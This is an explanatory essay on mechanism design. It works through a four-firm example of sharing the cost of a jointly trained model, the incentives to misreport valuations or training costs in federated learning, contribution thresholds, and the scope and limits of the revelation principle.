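# Truthful reporting of private costs and valuations: why self-reports can be manipulated and what contribution thresholds can do about it

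## What must a group know before it can share the cost of a common good?

Cost sharing is one of the classic problems of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. A group that can buy or build something all its members would use has to decide whether it is worth the money and how much each member should pay. Both decisions depend on what the thing is worth to each member. Only that member knows this value, and a member whose bill depends on reporting it has a reason to misstate it. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, gives the examples of farmers who share the cost of an irrigation system and adult siblings who share the care of their parents. More recently, organisations that train a machine-learning model together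 have run into the same problem.

### Four firms and one model

Four firms are deciding whether to pay jointly for a trained model, such as one that spots faulty parts on a production line. The model costs 120 (in thousands of dollars, say). Each firm's *valuation*, written v, is the most it would pay to have the model: 70 for Firm 1, 50 for Firm 2, 35 for Firm 3 and 20 for Firm 4. A cheaper version of the example keeps these valuations and lowers the cost to 100.

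No firm would buy the model alone, since even Firm 1 would be paying 120 for something worth 70 to it. But the four firms should buy it together. Once the model exists, a copy for another firm costs nothing and doesn't reduce what the others get from it, so the group should compare the cost with the sum of all four valuations, which is 175. Buying the model leaves the group 55 better off if it costs 120, and 75 better off if it costs 100.

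| | Valuation | Gain if each pays 30 (cost 120) | Gain if each pays 25 (cost 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 70 | 40 | 45 |
| Firm 2 | 50 | 20 | 25 |
| Firm 3 | 35 | 5 | 10 |
| Firm 4 | 20 | −10 | −5 |
| Group | 175 | 55 | 75 |

The arithmetic is trivial for anyone who knows the valuations. A coordinator who doesn't know them might propose to split the 120 equally and take a vote. Firms 1, 2 and 3 would vote yes and Firm 4 would vote no. If the valuations were instead 35, 35, 35 and 5, the firms would vote the same way, but the model would be worth only 110 in total, so the majority would approve a purchase that costs the group 10 more than it is worth. Requiring unanimity can block a worthwhile purchase, because with the original valuations Firm 4 could veto one that would gain the group 55. The right decision depends on how much each firm would gain or lose, and a yes-or-no vote doesn't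 reveal those amounts.

Dividing the cost takes still more information. The sum of the valuations is enough to decide whether to buy the model, but the coordinator needs each firm's valuation to be sure that no firm pays more than the model is worth to it. Payments of 48, 34, 24 and 14, roughly in proportion to the valuations, cover the cost of 120 and leave every firm better off. But the coordinator can calculate these payments only from valuations that the firms keep private.

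### Rules and reports

Economists use the word *type* for everything a member knows privately that matters to the decision. In the four-firm example, a type is a single number, the firm's valuation.

A *mechanism* is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns the members' messages into a decision, contributions and payments. The messages can take any form. For example, the four firms could pass round a hat and buy the model if they collect 120, so that each firm's message is the money it puts in. In a *direct mechanism*, each member reports its type. Here, each firm would write down a valuation, and the coordinator would buy the model if the four valuations added up to at least 120. Firm 1 would be free to write a number other than 70. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) describes a rule of this kind as the public project problem, in which the good is a bridge and everybody pays an equal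 share of the cost.

Two standards describe when a firm has reason to report truthfully, and they differ in how much the firm has to assume about the others. A mechanism is *dominant-strategy truthful* if reporting the truth is at least as good for a member as any other report, whatever the others report. Firm 3 could then report the truth without considering what its partners will do, even if it suspected all of them of lying. A mechanism is *Bayesian truthful* if the truth is a member's best report on average, given its beliefs about the others and provided that they too are truthful. This standard is weaker because Firm 3, having seen the other three reports, might well find that some lie would have left it better off, though it could not have known beforehand which one. The guarantee also depends on the members' beliefs, so a designer who misjudges what Firm 3 expects of its partners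 may also misjudge what Firm 3 will report. Much of the literature uses "incentive compatible" for either standard, which can confuse readers, but Apt reserves the phrase for the dominant-strategy one.

Truthfulness alone is easy to achieve. If a coordinator ignores every report and never buys the good, the mechanism is dominant-strategy truthful but useless. So economists ask for other properties as well.

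A decision is *efficient* if it maximises the members' total value minus the total cost. For the four firms, the efficient decision is to buy the model and give it to all of them. Leaving out Firm 4 would lower the gain from 55 to 35 without reducing the cost of 120.

*Voluntary participation* means that no member ends up worse off than if it had stayed out. Apt's equal shares violate this condition because Firm 4 pays 30 for a model worth 20 to it. The condition is harder to meet when staying out is worth more. Staying out is worth zero to the four firms because none of them can afford the model alone. *Paid with Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies firms that could each train a smaller model on their own, so a joint scheme must bring each firm at least as much profit as its own model would.

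A mechanism is *self-financing* if the members' payments cover the cost without outside money. Here the four payments must total at least 120. Some economists require the payments to match the cost exactly, because if the firms pay 130 and the extra 10 leaves the group, the firms are 10 poorer.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences surveys results showing that, in broad classes of cases, no rule can meet all of these demands at once.

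### From public finance to joint training

The question came from public finance, where the worry was that nobody would admit to wanting a common good such as a bridge or a drainage system. Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1954 that no system could supply such goods efficiently, because "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". A more hopeful line of work began in 1961, when William Vickrey described a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, and in which bidding honestly is each bidder's best strategy. Leonid Hurwicz developed the general framework. He defined a mechanism as a system of messages plus a rule (1960), then added the requirement that honesty be in each participant's own interest (1972). Hurwicz shared the 2007 economics prize with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. In its leaflet for the general public, *The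 Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences observes that groups sometimes drop desirable joint projects because the beneficiaries cannot agree on how to share the costs, and that some beneficiaries understate their benefits to pay less.

In joint model training, each participant's cost of contributing is a second private number. Wang and colleagues give the example of computing firms that pool their GPUs, the chips used for training, to produce a language model that writes code. Each firm has its own vendor prices and maintenance bills, and therefore its own cost per unit contributed. A coordinator can ask for that cost but cannot check the answer without an expensive audit.

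Much of this work concerns *federated learning*, a way to train one model on data that stay with their owners. H. Brendan McMahan and co-authors introduced the term in 2016, with mobile phones in mind. Training usually proceeds in rounds. Each member trains the current shared model on its own data and uploads the resulting update to a central server, which merges the updates into a new model that the members download for the next round. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the phone setting, which can involve up to ten billion devices, from one whose members are organisations such as hospitals or banks, typically between 2 and 100 of them. The four firms belong in the smaller setting. Drug companies already train shared models this way on networks run by Apheris, a software vendor.

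Adoption of cross-silo federated learning among organisations is still limited. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on such projects and found that the most common points of failure were negotiations over infrastructure cost, privacy and incentives. Some interviewees also worried that members with little data gain unfairly from those with a lot. Every project they heard about ran under legal contracts, and every deployment had a single trusted coordinator. The textbook coordinator, who announces a rule and collects reports, is therefore fairly realistic. However, the study did not set out to measure how often members misstate their costs, and this cannot be estimated from 21 interviews.

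### Paying in money and paying in work

In the money version a member's payoff is its valuation minus its payment. If Firm i receives the model and pays pᵢ, then

$$u_i = v_i - p_i$$

and a firm that stays out and pays nothing gets zero. Firm 1, paying 48, ends up with 70 − 48 = 22. The formula carries an assumption that is easy to miss: a unit of money counts the same to a firm however much it has already paid. That is reasonable for a company making a modest purchase and less so for one near bankruptcy.

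In the training version members pay with work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Collaboration in Participant-Centric Federated Learning*, write the payoff of member k in one round of training as

$$U_k = \theta_k \ln\left(1+\sqrt{B}\right) - A_k B_k$$

Here Bₖ is the number of data examples that member k processes in the round (its batch size), and B is the total over all members. The logarithm represents model quality, which rises with total work but flattens out, so going from 400 examples to 800 raises it by only about 11 per cent. The member's valuation of that quality is θₖ (theta), and Aₖ is its *unit training cost*, the cost of processing one more example. Suppose a member with θ = 50 and A = 0.1 processes 100 examples while the others process 300. Its payoff is 50 × ln 21 − 10, or about 142. If it had done nothing and still received the model, its payoff would have been about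 145, so it has an incentive to free-ride. Huang and colleagues say that their results hold for other functions that rise and flatten in the same way, so the general form of the payoff is the value of model quality minus unit cost times work done.

A type in this setting is therefore a pair of numbers, θ and A. An engineer could measure the unit cost, A, only in part. Huang and colleagues calculate it from the energy and time that one example takes, each multiplied by a weight for how much the member minds spending it. Two firms with identical machines can have different unit costs because one is in more of a hurry. The model also treats all members' data as statistically alike, so members' contributions differ only in quantity.

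### Can the group withhold the model?

Economists usually call something a public good if one person's use of it does not reduce another's and nobody can be kept from using it. Street lighting is an example. One member's use of a trained model does not reduce another's, since copies are free, but whether members can be kept from using it depends on the arrangement. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) treats the jointly trained model as non-excludable, so every member benefits regardless of what it contributed. Huang and colleagues let the server refuse the model to members who contribute too little. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2022), adjust the accuracy of the model each member receives according to what it contributed.

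An *excludable good* is one that an extra user can have at no extra cost but that the group can withhold from those who do not contribute. The four firms' model is excludable as long as the developer hands out copies only with the coordinator's approval. Federated learning makes exclusion a little harder because members download the current model in every round to train it, so a member that takes part until the last round already has something close to the finished product. Exclusion must therefore come early to be effective, so Huang and colleagues apply their test to the batch size that a member promises.

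### Two thresholds with one name

"Contribution threshold" can mean either of two quite different rules.

An *access threshold* is the minimum contribution, in money or work, that a member must make to receive the good. Suppose the model costs 100 and the coordinator sets the access threshold at 34. Firms 1, 2 and 3 each gain by paying it, though Firm 3 gains only 1. Firm 4 would lose 14, so it stays out. The coordinator collects 102 and buys the model. Huang and colleagues' minimum batch size is also an access threshold, measured in processed examples. A member that falls short of it does not get the model and ends the round with a payoff of zero.

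A *provision threshold* is the total that the group must raise before the good is produced. In the hat example, the threshold is 120. If the firms put in 50, 40, 20 and 10, they get the model, and Firm 4 pays only 10 for it. If Firm 2 puts in 39 instead of 40, the total is 119 and none of them gets it. Apt's rule for the bridge is similar, but its threshold applies to the sum of the reported valuations instead of the sum of the money.

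Under a provision threshold, Firm 2 may hold back in the hope that Firm 1 will fill the gap. An access threshold prevents Firm 2 from getting a copy through anyone else's payment, but it doesn't ensure that the group raises enough money. A group can combine the two rules by asking at least 34 of any firm that wants a copy and buying only once the total covers the cost. This works if the model costs 100, since the three minimum payments add up to 102. If it costs 120, they fall 18 short, and unless some firm volunteers more than its minimum, nobody gets a model that is worth 175 to the four of them.

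## How does a member gain by misreporting its valuation or its cost?

The best lie depends on how the coordinator uses the report. The same firm may gain by understating its valuation under one rule and by exaggerating it under another, even if the model and the price stay the same. Suppose, for example, that one of the four firms considers lying while the other three are honest. Their valuations are again 70, 50, 35 and 20, and the model costs 120.

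### Shares in proportion to reported valuations

Suppose the coordinator buys the model if the reported valuations add up to at least 120, and divides the cost in proportion to the reports. If everyone is honest, Firm 1 pays 70/175 of the cost, which is 48, and gains 22. The other three valuations add up to 105, so if Firm 1 reports r instead of 70, it pays

$$p_1 = 120 \times \frac{r}{r+105}$$

provided that r is at least 15. A report of 30 cuts its payment to 26.7 and raises its gain to 43.3. The other firms make up the difference, paying 93.3 between them instead of 72. If Firm 1 goes all the way down to 15, the reports total exactly 120 and it pays 15. Each of the others then pays exactly what the model is worth to it, and Firm 1 keeps the group's whole gain of 55. Below 15 the project dies and Firm 1 gets nothing.

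Any one of the smaller firms can go further and report zero. The valuations of Firms 1, 3 and 4 total 125, which is enough to buy the model, so Firm 2 could report zero and get it free. Firm 3 or Firm 4 alone could do the same. But if Firms 2 and 3 both report zero, the reports total 90 and nobody gets the model. If every firm reports half its valuation, the total is 87.5, and the group misses a purchase that would have left it 55 better off.

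The textbook chapter *Public Goods* reduces the problem to two players. Each values a good at 1, the good costs 1, and each player can report only 0 or 1. A player who reports 0 gets the good free if the other reports 1. If the other reports 0, the player loses nothing by also reporting 0, because reporting 1 would mean paying 1 for something worth 1. So reporting 0 is never worse than reporting truthfully and is sometimes better. Both players report 0, and they go without a good whose combined value to them is twice its cost. This happens partly because they can report only 0 or 1. If they could also report one half, and each expected the other to do so, neither would gain by changing its report and they would get the good.

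### Equal shares, or somebody else's money

Now suppose the coordinator still adds up the reports to decide whether to buy, but charges every firm 30. A firm can no longer lower its bill by understating its valuation. It can only influence the decision.

The less favourable valuations of 35, 35, 35 and 5 total 110, which is below the cost of 120, so if the firms are honest the coordinator rightly doesn't buy. But each of the first three firms would gain 5 from a purchase, and any one of them can bring it about by reporting 45. Firm 4 then loses 25, and the group as a whole loses 10. Firm 4 can respond by reporting 0, but the others can then raise their reports further. As Apt points out, a member that values the project above its cost share should report the full cost of 120, which guarantees the purchase whatever the others report. A member that values it below its share should report 0.

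With reports like these, the group buys the model whenever a single firm gains from it. It could spend 120 on a model worth 31 to one firm and nothing to the other three. *Public Goods* gives a two-player version with valuations of 0 and 3/4, a cost of 1 and a charge of 1/2 each. The player with the valuation of 3/4 exaggerates it and gains 1/4, while the other player loses 1/2.

Exaggeration is even more expensive when outsiders pay. Suppose the model costs 300 and a public grant covers the whole price. Every firm wants it, since even Firm 4 would get something worth 20 for free, and any one firm can secure it by reporting a valuation of 300. Taxpayers then spend 300 on a model worth 175. A firm has a reason to understate its valuation only if the purchase would harm it, for example by helping a competitor.

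### Reimbursed work and unpaid work

Members that contribute work can also misreport their unit training cost. Suppose each firm has to process 100,000 examples, and that a thousand examples cost Firm 1 $80, Firm 2 $100, Firm 3 $120 and Firm 4 $150. The work then costs them $8,000, $10,000, $12,000 and $15,000, or $45,000 in total. A sponsor agrees to reimburse the costs they report, as long as the total is no more than $60,000.

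An honest firm breaks even on the work. If Firm 1 reports $130 per thousand examples instead of $80, it receives 13 for work that costs it 8. If the other firms report honestly, Firm 1 can report up to $230, which brings the total claims to 60 and gives it a profit of 15. But if all four firms overstate their costs by 40 per cent, the claims total 63 and the sponsor withdraws. Replacing the sponsor with a common fund, financed equally by the four firms, would reduce the incentive to exaggerate but not remove it, because Firm 1 would pay only a quarter of the amount it overclaimed.

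Firms also overstate their costs when the work is unpaid, in this case to avoid doing it. Suppose the group needs only one firm to process 100,000 examples, everyone will share the result, and the coordinator gives the job to the firm that reports the lowest cost. Firm 1 should do it, at a cost of $8,000. But if Firm 1 reports $101 per thousand examples, the job goes to Firm 2, whose cost is $10,000. Firm 2 has the same incentive to pass the job to Firm 3. If the coordinator rejects any report above $200 as implausible, each firm's safest choice is to report exactly $200, whatever it expects the others to report. The coordinator then learns nothing from the reports and has to choose a firm at random, so the work costs $11,250 on average.

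A member can also gain by understating its cost. Suppose the coordinator again picks the firm with the lowest reported cost, but pays it a fixed fee of 14. Firm 3, whose true cost is 12, now gains 2 if it understates its cost enough to be picked.

### Which way the lie runs

For valuations, a firm's choice comes down to two quantities. Write P(r) for the chance that the group buys the model when the firm reports r, and p(r) for what the firm expects to pay if it does. The firm's expected gain is

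$$U(r) = P(r) \times \bigl(v - p(r)\bigr)$$

Under proportional shares, a higher report raises both P and p, so the firm gets the model more often but pays more for it. It understates its valuation as long as the saving outweighs the risk of not getting the model. Under equal shares, p is fixed at 30, so only P matters. A firm with v above 30 wants P as high as possible and a firm with v below 30 wants it as low as possible, so neither has a reason to report anything but the most extreme value.

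| Rule | What a higher report changes | Profitable lie |
|---|---|---|
| Cost shared in proportion to valuations | Purchase more likely, own bill higher | Understate valuation |
| Cost shared equally | Purchase more likely, own bill unchanged | Exaggerate if v is above the share, understate if below |
| Reported unit costs reimbursed | Own income higher, sponsor more likely to withdraw | Overstate cost |
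| Unpaid work goes to the lowest reported cost | Own chance of getting the job lower | Overstate cost |

A report can also change what the other members pay. Firm 1's report of 30 cost its partners 21.3, but that isn't why Firm 1 made it. If a report affected only the other firms' bills, Firm 1 would have no financial reason to lie, unless it wanted to hurt a rival. Vickrey's auction uses this principle by not letting the winner's own bid set the price.

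### How far to go

Firm 1 could choose to report 15 only because it knew what the others would report. Suppose instead that it thinks their reports will total either 105, if they are honest, or 80, if they are understating too.

| Firm 1's report | Its gain if the others total 105 | Its gain if the others total 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (the truth) | 22 | 14 |
| 40 | 36.9 | 30 |
| 15 | 55 | 0 |

In both cases, Firm 1 does better by reporting 40 than by reporting the truth. It should risk reporting 15 only if it puts the chance of a total of 105 above about 62 per cent, so a firm that trusts its partners to be honest will misreport by more.

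Under proportional shares, a firm gains by slightly understating its valuation, even if it knows very little about the other firms. If its report only just brings the total up to 120, the firm pays exactly what it reported, so an honest firm pays its full valuation and gains nothing. By reporting slightly less, it risks losing only purchases from which it would have gained almost nothing, and it saves money on all the rest. The same reasoning applies to an auction in which the winner pays its own bid. In Apt's example, a bidder who values an object at 24 and faces bids of 18 and 21 gains nothing by bidding 24, but gains 2 by bidding 22.

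Misstating a cost is a similar gamble. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, considers a seller who values an object at either 0 or 80 and a buyer who values it at either 20 or 100. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's reported value is higher, has them trade at the price halfway between the two reports. A seller who values the object at 0 and says so will sell it for either 10 or 50, which averages 30. If the seller claims 80 instead, the buyer who values the object at 20 won't trade, but the buyer who values it at 100 will pay 90, so the seller's average rises to 45.

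With different odds, the seller can do better by being honest. If q is the chance that the buyer's value is 100, an honest seller expects to gain 10 + 40q and a lying seller 90q, so lying is better only if q is above one fifth. A buyer with a value of 100 has the same reason to claim 20. If both lie, they miss a trade worth 100 to the pair.

Lies can also cancel each other out. If all four firms report 70 per cent of their valuations, the total is 122.5 and the coordinator buys the model. Each firm pays what it would have paid if all had been honest, because the proportions are the same, so nobody gains. The group also comes close to losing the model, since at two thirds of the true valuations the total is 116.7 and the purchase fails.

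The smaller the group's gain from a purchase, the smaller the misreports that can prevent it. If the model cost 160, buying it would still leave the group 15 better off, but the firms would not buy it if each understated its valuation by a tenth.

Understating is a bigger problem in large groups, where it is less risky because one member's report is less likely to decide the outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a result by George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite for projects that need unanimous, voluntary support. As the number of members grows, the probability that they fund the project falls towards zero. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that the project could make all of them better off.

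### Samuelson's objection and Hurwicz's question

Samuelson's 1954 remark about false signals responded to a literature on the voluntary financing of public goods. Its contributors included the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, after whom economists name a scheme of personal prices. *Public Goods* explains how the scheme works for two people. A government announces what share of the cost each will bear, and each states how much of the good they want at that share. If the answers differ, the government adjusts the shares and asks again until both want the same amount. The result is efficient if both answer honestly. But a person who knows how the other will respond can understate how much of the good they want and steer the process to an outcome they prefer.

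Samuelson expected everyone to "pretend to have less interest in a given collective activity" than they really had. As Hammond recounts in *The Economist as Social Physician*, Samuelson's article was two and a half pages long and named no example of a collective good. Samuelson argued that a best allocation exists, and that someone with enough knowledge could find it by comparing all the possibilities. He argued that markets and voluntary finance could not find it, because people would hide their valuations in the hope that others would pay. He considered indoctrinating people to report honestly, but found this unworkable because they could not be relied on to follow the rules. A year later he wrote that his article had also ruled out voting as a way to find the best allocation.

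Samuelson's prediction that members will understate their interest fits proportional shares well. He had in mind arrangements where a higher report brings a higher bill, which gives members a reason to understate. His prediction doesn't fit equal shares or outside funding, where supporters overstate their interest.

Hurwicz turned the objection into the question of which rules would give people no reason to lie. *Incentive Compatibility* (Ledyard, 1989) credits him with the concept in its title. The lies that matter most in this framework are those that no outsider could detect, because the liar behaves just as an honest person with different tastes would. Firm 1's report of 30 is such a lie, since a firm that really valued the model at 30 would report the same.

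Hurwicz also showed that the same problem arises with private goods. In an ordinary market with a limited number of traders, a buyer can push the price down by acting as if it wanted less than it does. Later work has therefore asked when public goods are harder to supply than private ones. *The Theory of Incentive Mechanisms and the Samuelson Critique* concludes that this requires both a large group and a designer who uses only rules that don't depend on assumptions about what members believe.

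### False numbers, hidden effort and corrupted data

The lies so far all concern a number that only the member knows, but a member can also cheat after reporting honestly. Suppose it truthfully reports a unit training cost of 0.1 and agrees to process 100 examples, but processes only 60. It saves 4 by shirking. Economists call the difficulty of getting honest reports *adverse selection* and the difficulty of getting people to do work that others can't observe *moral hazard*. Myerson requires a sound plan to deal with both, so that members do best by reporting honestly what they know and doing what the plan asks.

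Corrupting the data or the training results is a separate problem. A member might process all 100 examples but label them wrongly, or compute a proper update to the shared model and then alter it before sending it. This doesn't necessarily save any work, and the motive may be sabotage or something innocent. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* that a member may add noise to its update to protect its privacy, and that the server doesn't directly observe what members do on their own machines.

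*Incentivizing Inclusive Contributions in Model Sharing Markets* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) covers misreporting and tampering in separate experiments. In one, a member misstates its training cost or the size of its dataset. In another, an attacker alters the updates, for example by flipping their signs or using random noise.

Misreported costs need a different remedy from missing or faulty work. A well-chosen payment rule can make it best for a firm to report its true cost even if nobody checks that cost. But no such rule will reveal that a firm processed 60 examples instead of 100, or that its labels are wrong. To find that out, the coordinator has to measure the work or test the results.

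Sometimes a member's report is the data it submits. *Mechanism Design for Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studies companies that may hold back data because a better shared model would also help their competitors. It assumes that the platform can verify how much valid data each company submits. A company can then pretend to have less data than it does, by submitting only part of it or mixing in fakes, but it can't pretend to have more.

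This one-way limit gives the designer more freedom. Chen and colleagues argue that if companies could fake better datasets at will, any truthful rule would have to leave them all equally well off. Otherwise, a company with poor data would fake a better dataset and collect the better reward.

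## What does the revelation principle prove, and where does it stop?

Each rule for sharing the cost of the four firms' model gave at least one firm a reason to lie. Instead of asking for valuations directly, a coordinator could try an auction or several rounds of haggling, but nobody could check every possible mechanism. The *revelation principle* makes checking them all unnecessary. Whatever a group can achieve in equilibrium under some mechanism, it can also achieve under a direct mechanism in which telling the truth is an equilibrium.

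### Letting the coordinator do the lying

A *strategy* is a member's plan for which message to send, given its type. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each member, in which no member gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.

The revelation principle has one version for each standard of truthfulness. If a mechanism gives each member a strategy that is never worse than any other, whatever the others do, then some dominant-strategy truthful direct mechanism produces the same outcome as the original for every combination of types. If the members' strategies are best only on average, then some Bayesian truthful direct mechanism produces the same outcomes as the original.

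The proof is short. Take any mechanism, and write g for the rule that turns messages into a decision and payments. Take an equilibrium in which member i sends the message sᵢ(tᵢ) when its type is tᵢ. Now let the coordinator ask for types instead, work out the message that each member would have sent, and apply the old rule to those messages:

$$h(t_1,\dots,t_n) = g\bigl(s_1(t_1),\dots,s_n(t_n)\bigr)$$

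If everyone is honest, the outcome is the same as under the original mechanism. A member cannot gain by lying, because the coordinator follows that member's own strategy and, as Myerson puts it, "nobody can gain by lying to himself". Suppose Member 1 reports a false type, t′. The coordinator then sends s₁(t′), a message Member 1 could have sent itself originally. Because the original strategies were an equilibrium, s₁(t₁) was at least as good for Member 1.

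The argument also works for the dominant-strategy version, because the coordinator only sends messages that the others could have sent themselves.

### A first-price auction that halves the bids

Two bidders submit sealed bids for an object, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each bidder knows its own value, and considers the other's equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. To see why, suppose the other bidder does so. Its bid is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and ½, so a bid of b wins with probability 2b (as long as b is no more than ½). A bidder with value v expects to gain

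$$2b\,(v-b)$$

which is largest at b = v/2.

The direct version does the halving automatically. The auctioneer asks for the two values, gives the object to the bidder with the higher report, and charges it half of what it reported. If the other bidder is honest, a report of r wins with probability r, so the expected gain is r(v − r/2). This is largest at r = v, which is the truth. For a bidder with a value of 0.8:

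| Report | Chance of winning | Price | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 (the truth) | 80% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The same bidder wins as in the original auction and pays the same price. But the mechanism is only Bayesian truthful. If this bidder knew that the other had reported 0.5, it would report just over 0.5 and pay about 0.25 instead of 0.40. In Vickrey's auction, it would gain nothing by misreporting, even if it knew the other's report.

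### What follows, and what doesn't

The designer can now restrict the search to truthful direct mechanisms. Myerson's seller and buyer from the previous section show how much easier this makes it. The seller values an object at 0 or 80, the buyer at 20 or 100, and splitting the difference rewards lies. Call a seller with a value of 0 and a buyer with a value of 100 "eager". Myerson considers plans that treat the two sides alike. If both are eager, they trade at 50. If only one is, they trade with probability q, at a price that gives the eager one a gain of y. An eager seller who is honest expects ½qy + 25, and one who pretends to value the object at 80 expects ½q(100 − y). Honesty is therefore best if

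$$q \le \frac{25}{50-y}$$

The trader who isn't eager will only accept the deal if y is at most 20, so q can be at most 5/6. By the revelation principle, no haggling procedure that treats the two sides alike can do better, so the pair will miss a worthwhile trade in at least one case out of twelve. Even this plan depends on separate, confidential reports, because an eager seller who learned that the buyer had reported 100 could expect 66.7 from lying and only 50 from honesty.

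The truthful version has the same outcomes as the original, including the bad ones. In one equilibrium under the split-the-difference rule, the seller always claims 80 and the buyer reports honestly, so a buyer with a value of 20 never trades. In the truthful version, the mediator treats every seller as if they had reported 80. The seller no longer has a reason to lie, but a seller with a value of 0 and a buyer with a value of 20 still miss a trade worth 20.

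The principle also doesn't make any particular rule truthful. Proportional shares are a direct mechanism, but they still reward firms for understating their valuations. If no mechanism has the efficient outcome as an equilibrium, the coordinator can't build a truthful direct mechanism that achieves it. Peter Hammond (1989), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, notes that the principle gives a necessary condition, which people often mistake for a sufficient one. The principle assumes that members follow their equilibrium strategies, so it isn't evidence that real people will be honest.

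The revelation principle is very useful for proving that something is impossible. The truthful version of a mechanism keeps every decision and payment, so it is self-financing if the original was. If no truthful direct mechanism has a certain combination of properties, no other mechanism has it in equilibrium either. When a good truthful mechanism does exist, the group need not use it in that form. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes how researchers find the best direct mechanism and then translate it into something more realistic.

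Several researchers discovered the principle independently in the 1970s. The Academy credits the first version, for dominant strategies, to Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), which also proved that any significant voting system without an element of chance is open to strategic voting. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin gave a general proof for dominant strategies in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (1979). They also helped extend the principle to Bayesian equilibrium, as did Myerson in *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem* (1979), which had circulated as a discussion paper since 1977. Myerson later extended the principle to hidden actions, where the coordinator also tells members what to do, and reporting truthfully and obeying is an equilibrium.

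### A second equilibrium beside the truthful one

The proof shows that honesty is an equilibrium, but there may be others. A direct mechanism has only one message for each type, and the messages the coordinator removed may have been preventing a bad outcome. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example with two people who each have two possible types but three possible messages. In the original game, every equilibrium in dominant strategies leads to an acceptable outcome. When the third messages are removed, each person also has a lie that never leaves them worse off than the truth would. If both people tell that lie, they get an outcome when another would have been better for everyone. This can happen only if people are indifferent between some outcomes. Dasgupta and colleagues think it reasonable to expect honesty from someone who loses nothing by it.

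The problem is harder to dismiss in the Bayesian version. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, describes two members whose types are each 0 or 1. Each gets 0 if both are honest or both lie, and −1 if only one of them lies. It is an equilibrium for both to be honest and also for both to lie, although the designer may much prefer honesty. Whitmeyer adds a third message that is better for each member than lying, whatever the other does. Once lying is ruled out, honesty is better than the third message, so it is the only equilibrium left. No direct mechanism can achieve this, because members can report only their types. Whitmeyer proves that the principle holds in every setting only for a designer who assumes that members will play the equilibrium the designer likes best.

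Members may well prefer a different equilibrium to the honest one. Hammond cites work by Joel Demski and David Sappington in which two agents who know about each other switch together to a dishonest equilibrium and both gain. If types are independent and the designer can set payments freely, Whitmeyer shows how to make honesty the only equilibrium while coming as close as desired to the original result. The designer adds payments that average zero for a member as long as the others are honest, but not if they lie. These payments may have to be large, which limits their use in a group of firms with little cash. The Academy credits Maskin with the first general answer, in 1977, to when a mechanism can have only good equilibria.

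### Knowing which strategy to copy

To halve the bids, the auctioneer must know that halving is the equilibrium strategy, which depends on what the bidders believe about each other. If high values were more common, so that the chance of a value below x was x² instead of x, each bidder would bid two thirds of its value. An ordinary first-price auction would need no change, because the bidders would adjust their own bids. But an auctioneer who kept halving the reports would give bidders a reason to exaggerate. A bidder with a value of 0.6 would do best to report 0.8 if the other bidder were honest.

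Whitmeyer shows how general this problem is. If at least two members have more than one possible type, and the designer is unsure how likely the different types are, there are always some preferences for which an indirect mechanism beats every direct mechanism that stays truthful under all the possibilities. The designer can avoid this problem by asking members to report their beliefs as well as their types. Dominant-strategy mechanisms don't have it, because they don't depend on beliefs.

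A designer may also be unable to use a payment that the truthful version needs. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies rules that pay for accurate reports and also use those reports to decide on approval. The truthful version would charge the reporter a fixed amount on approval. If the designer cannot make that charge, any rule that screens reporters at all leads them to inflate their reports. The revelation principle still holds, but the designer cannot implement the truthful mechanism.

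### When the coordinator cannot keep a promise

The proof assumes that the coordinator will apply the announced rule and do nothing else with what it learns. Suppose a developer sells yearly access to a model and sets a separate price for each firm in each of two years. Of every ten firms, eight value a year's access at 70 and two at 35. If the developer can commit to charging 70 in both years, the eight firms buy both times and the developer earns 1,120 from every ten firms.

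If the developer can't commit, the firms have to consider what their first purchase will reveal. Suppose the price is 70 in the first year and all eight buy. The developer then knows that the other two value access at 35, and offers it to them at that price in the second year. Any one of the eight would therefore have done better to refuse at first and gain 35 later.

In equilibrium, each of the eight firms with a valuation of 70 refuses with probability one quarter. On average six firms buy and four refuse, and two of those four have a valuation of 70. The developer can earn 140 from the four by charging either 35 or 70, so it may as well stay at 70, in which case a firm gains nothing by refusing. The developer earns 980 in total. A firm with a valuation of 70 loses nothing by revealing it, but the developer cannot count on the firm to do so.

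In *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, Bester and Strausz (2001) proved that this pattern holds generally when a designer deals with a single agent. The designer can still use a direct mechanism in which reporting truthfully is one of the agent's best strategies, but the agent may not always do so.

In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Doval and Skreta (2018) restore full honesty by controlling what the designer learns. Each firm reports its valuation confidentially to a device, which passes on only part of the information. In the example, the device would identify six of the eight firms with high valuations and leave the other two grouped with the low ones. The developer would know only that each of the remaining four was equally likely to have a high or a low valuation. Doval and Skreta show that mechanisms of this kind can reproduce every equilibrium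 outcome, as long as each later choice is in the designer's own interest given what it has learned.

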